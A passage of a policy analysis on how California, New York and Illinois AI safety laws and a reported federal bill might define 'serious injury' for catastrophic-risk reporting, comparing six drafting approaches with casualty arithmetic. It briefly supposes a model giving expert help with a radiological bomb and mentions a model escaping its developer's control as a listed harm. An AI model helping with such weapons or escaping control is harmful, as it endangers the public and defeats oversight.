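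A definition could also come from federal law. Under a provision that CounselStack reproduces, California's emergency office can designate a federal law as an alternative to the state's reporting rule if the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. New York's office has the same option, and Illinois has a similar system with an added audit requirement. If Congress required developers to report attacks that killed or hospitalized more than 50 people, many companies might follow that test instead. A state that wanted to count simple fractures could argue that the federal law was too narrow to be equivalent and refuse to designate it.

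### Enforcement and honest mistakes

The attorneys general enforce all three laws. New York's maximum fines, set out in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), are the same as Illinois's, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead this work in November 2026. DIGIT receives the incident reports and the attorney general sues over missing ones, so the two New York offices will need to agree on what a serious injury is, or at least avoid contradicting each other.

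The New York State Senate text bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, like the California and Illinois bans, makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception doesn't cover a developer that fails to report an incident.

Suppose a model gives someone expert help with a radiological bomb, which kills 20 people and leaves 40 with simple broken arms. The developer counts the deaths but not the fractures, files no report, and announces that the attack didn't meet the legal threshold for a catastrophe.

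The exception may well protect the announcement. California's workplace law excludes simple fractures that need no hospital admission, so leaving them out is a reasonable reading even if a court later rejects it. The company would also have to show good faith, which would be easier if it had written down its reading before the attack and used it consistently. A company that had counted these fractures in every earlier assessment and dropped them the day after the attack would have more difficulty.

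The missing report is a bigger problem. If the court counted the fractures, the total would be 60 and the developer would have failed to report harm from a catastrophic risk, even if its mistake was sincere. In New York and Illinois, the developer could reply that the 72-hour deadline depends on facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and that it had no such belief because of how it read the law. The attorney general would answer that the developer knew all the facts and was wrong only about the law. This argument seems stronger, though an honest mistake might lead to a smaller fine.

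Neither defense would help a company that left out people who had stopped breathing and then recovered, because no sensible reading of "serious injury" excludes them. Where it is disputed whether an injury counts, a cautious developer would report anyway, since an unnecessary confidential report would do the company far less harm than a lawsuit.

### A bill that could block a model

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was promoting to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a test much like the one in SB 53. The government could block a model only if the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

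Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would assess each lab and its models. The lab could pay them, as long as this didn't affect their independence. An evaluator who found a risk of this size would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development or use.

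Under the state laws, a higher casualty estimate mostly means more planning and disclosure, but under this bill it could keep a product off the market. For example, an evaluator might expect a model to help someone make a germ that would kill 8 people, put 40 in the hospital and leave 300 ill at home. If only the dead and the hospital patients count, the total is 48 and the release could go ahead. If the people ill at home also count, the total is 348 and the judge could block it.

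News reports are inconsistent about whether the bill requires injuries to be serious. TechSpot describes a model that could "kill or seriously injure more than 50 people" and, a few lines later, one that could "kill or injure 50 or more people". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* uses "killing or injuring more than 50 people". If the bill omitted "seriously", the 300 people ill at home would almost certainly count, and the model in the example would be easy to block.

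Sending every case to one federal court would probably settle the meaning of "serious injury" faster than lawsuits in three states, but the judge might choose a narrow meaning. A judge would want to be sure that Congress meant to let the risk of 51 broken arms stop a release that cost billions of dollars, since that is a heavier burden than making the company plan for those injuries. State courts might then apply the same narrow reading to laws that only require disclosure. Congress could avoid this by defining the term in the bill.

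### Six ways to write a definition

To compare the options, suppose a second explosion kills 10 people and leaves 60 with injuries that a court might call serious. Hospitals admit 25 of the 60. The other 35 have simple broken arms and go home the same day. Of the 25 admitted, 12 have an injury that doctors would score as at least "serious" on a standard medical scale.

| Option | Casualty total | Main cost |
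|---|---|---|
| Refer to another law's definition | 35 or 70, depending on the law | The definition can change when the other law does |
| List the injuries that count | 70 if fractures are on the list | The list may leave out unusual kinds of harm |
| Count people who need inpatient treatment | 35 | Hospital practice affects who counts |
| Use a medical severity score | 22 | Scoring is slow and suits poison and infection badly |
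| Set separate limits for deaths and injuries | No combined total | An event can fall just short of both limits |
| Give each injury less weight than a death | 16 | Lawmakers must choose a weight and a new threshold |

Drafters could define "serious injury" in one line by referring to another law, as SB 53's whistleblower rules already do for several terms. The total for the explosion is 70 under California's criminal definition of serious bodily injury, which lists fractures, and 35 under its workplace definition, which depends mainly on hospital treatment. But the other law may change for unrelated reasons, as when New York changed its no-fault definition in May 2026 to make car insurance cheaper. Drafters could refer to the law as it stood on a particular date, but readers would then have to find the old version. Drafters would also need to remove irrelevant limits, such as the workplace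 law's requirement that an injury be work-related.

A list of injuries is quick to apply to wounds, because an official can count broken limbs, amputations and deep burns without predicting how anyone will recover. Lists work less well for germs and poisons, which can harm people in ways that drafters didn't expect. Lawmakers could end the list with "or any injury of similar gravity", but developers would then argue about what those words cover.

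Defining a serious injury as one that needs inpatient treatment avoids most of these problems and covers wounds, poisoning and disease with one test. The definition could include people who needed inpatient treatment but did not get a bed, and exclude stays for observation, to limit the effect of crowded hospitals and precautionary admissions. Doctors would still disagree about whether some patients needed inpatient treatment.

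Medical severity scores are more precise. The Abbreviated Injury Scale scores each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A patient's highest score is their MAIS (Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale), and the European Union's road safety statistics count a MAIS of 3 or above as a serious injury. A broken thigh bone usually scores 3 and a simple broken forearm 2, so the 35 people with broken arms wouldn't count under that threshold.

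Trained staff assign the scores from medical records, which could take weeks, while New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report. The scale measures physical trauma, such as car crash injuries. It has no good way to score an infection or nerve agent poisoning, so it is a poor choice for a law about biological and chemical weapons. Because the MAIS records only the worst injury, a person with four moderate injuries scores 2, the same as a person with one.

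China's 2007 rules on workplace accidents set separate thresholds for deaths and serious injuries. An accident reaches the highest of four grades if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes at least 100 million yuan in direct losses. The rules count acute industrial poisoning with the serious injuries, so there is no dispute over whether "injury" includes being poisoned. The explosion would fall in the second-highest grade, which starts at 10 deaths or 50 serious injuries.

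Separate limits for deaths and serious injuries let lawmakers treat a death as worse than an injury without a formula for combining the two, but they can produce odd results. An accident that killed 29 people and seriously injured 99 would miss the highest grade, while one that killed 30 and injured nobody would reach it. Lawmakers would also still need to define a serious injury, because someone has to decide which injuries count toward the 100.

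Britain's rail industry combines deaths and injuries in one figure called "fatalities and weighted injuries". It has traditionally counted a major injury as a tenth of a death, with far smaller weights for minor injuries and shock. At that weight, the explosion's 10 deaths and 60 serious injuries would total 16, compared with 70 if each injury counted as much as a death.

Weighting reduces the effect of borderline cases on the total. If a court excluded the 35 broken arms, the equal count would fall from 70 to 35, below the threshold, while the weighted count would fall only from 16 to 12.5. Weights could also help with psychological harm, because 60 witnesses with PTSD could add a little to the total without making a small attack legally count as a catastrophe.

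But if a serious injury counted as one tenth of a death, a threshold of more than 50 would be far too high. An attack that killed nobody would need more than 500 serious injuries to reach it. The Tokyo subway attack, with 12 deaths and 54 severe injuries by Byers's figures, would total only 17.4. Including the 980 people with moderate injuries at the same weight would raise the total to 115.4, so the result could still depend on whether "serious" covers moderate injuries.

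Legislators would therefore have to lower the threshold and defend how much a serious injury counts relative to a death. Current state laws implicitly treat the two as equal. China's highest grade implies that a little over three serious injuries are as bad as one death, and the British weight implies ten. None of these ratios is obviously right, and politicians might not want to explain any of them to people who have been seriously injured.

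For the AI laws, inpatient treatment seems the best starting point, with amputations and the loss of an eye added because they may not require a hospital stay. The definition should say "injury or illness" and include people who needed treatment but couldn't get it. It should also say whether psychiatric illness counts, since a hospital test alone would include the few psychiatric patients who were admitted and leave out most people with PTSD. Requiring inpatient treatment would also exclude simple broken arms, which is a drawback. A legislature that wanted to include them could add fractures of the arms and legs, which would bring the explosion's total back to 70.

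New York could adopt a definition like this by rule once the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rule would apply only under New York's law, but a company that had to use it there would have little reason to count the same injuries differently in California and Illinois.
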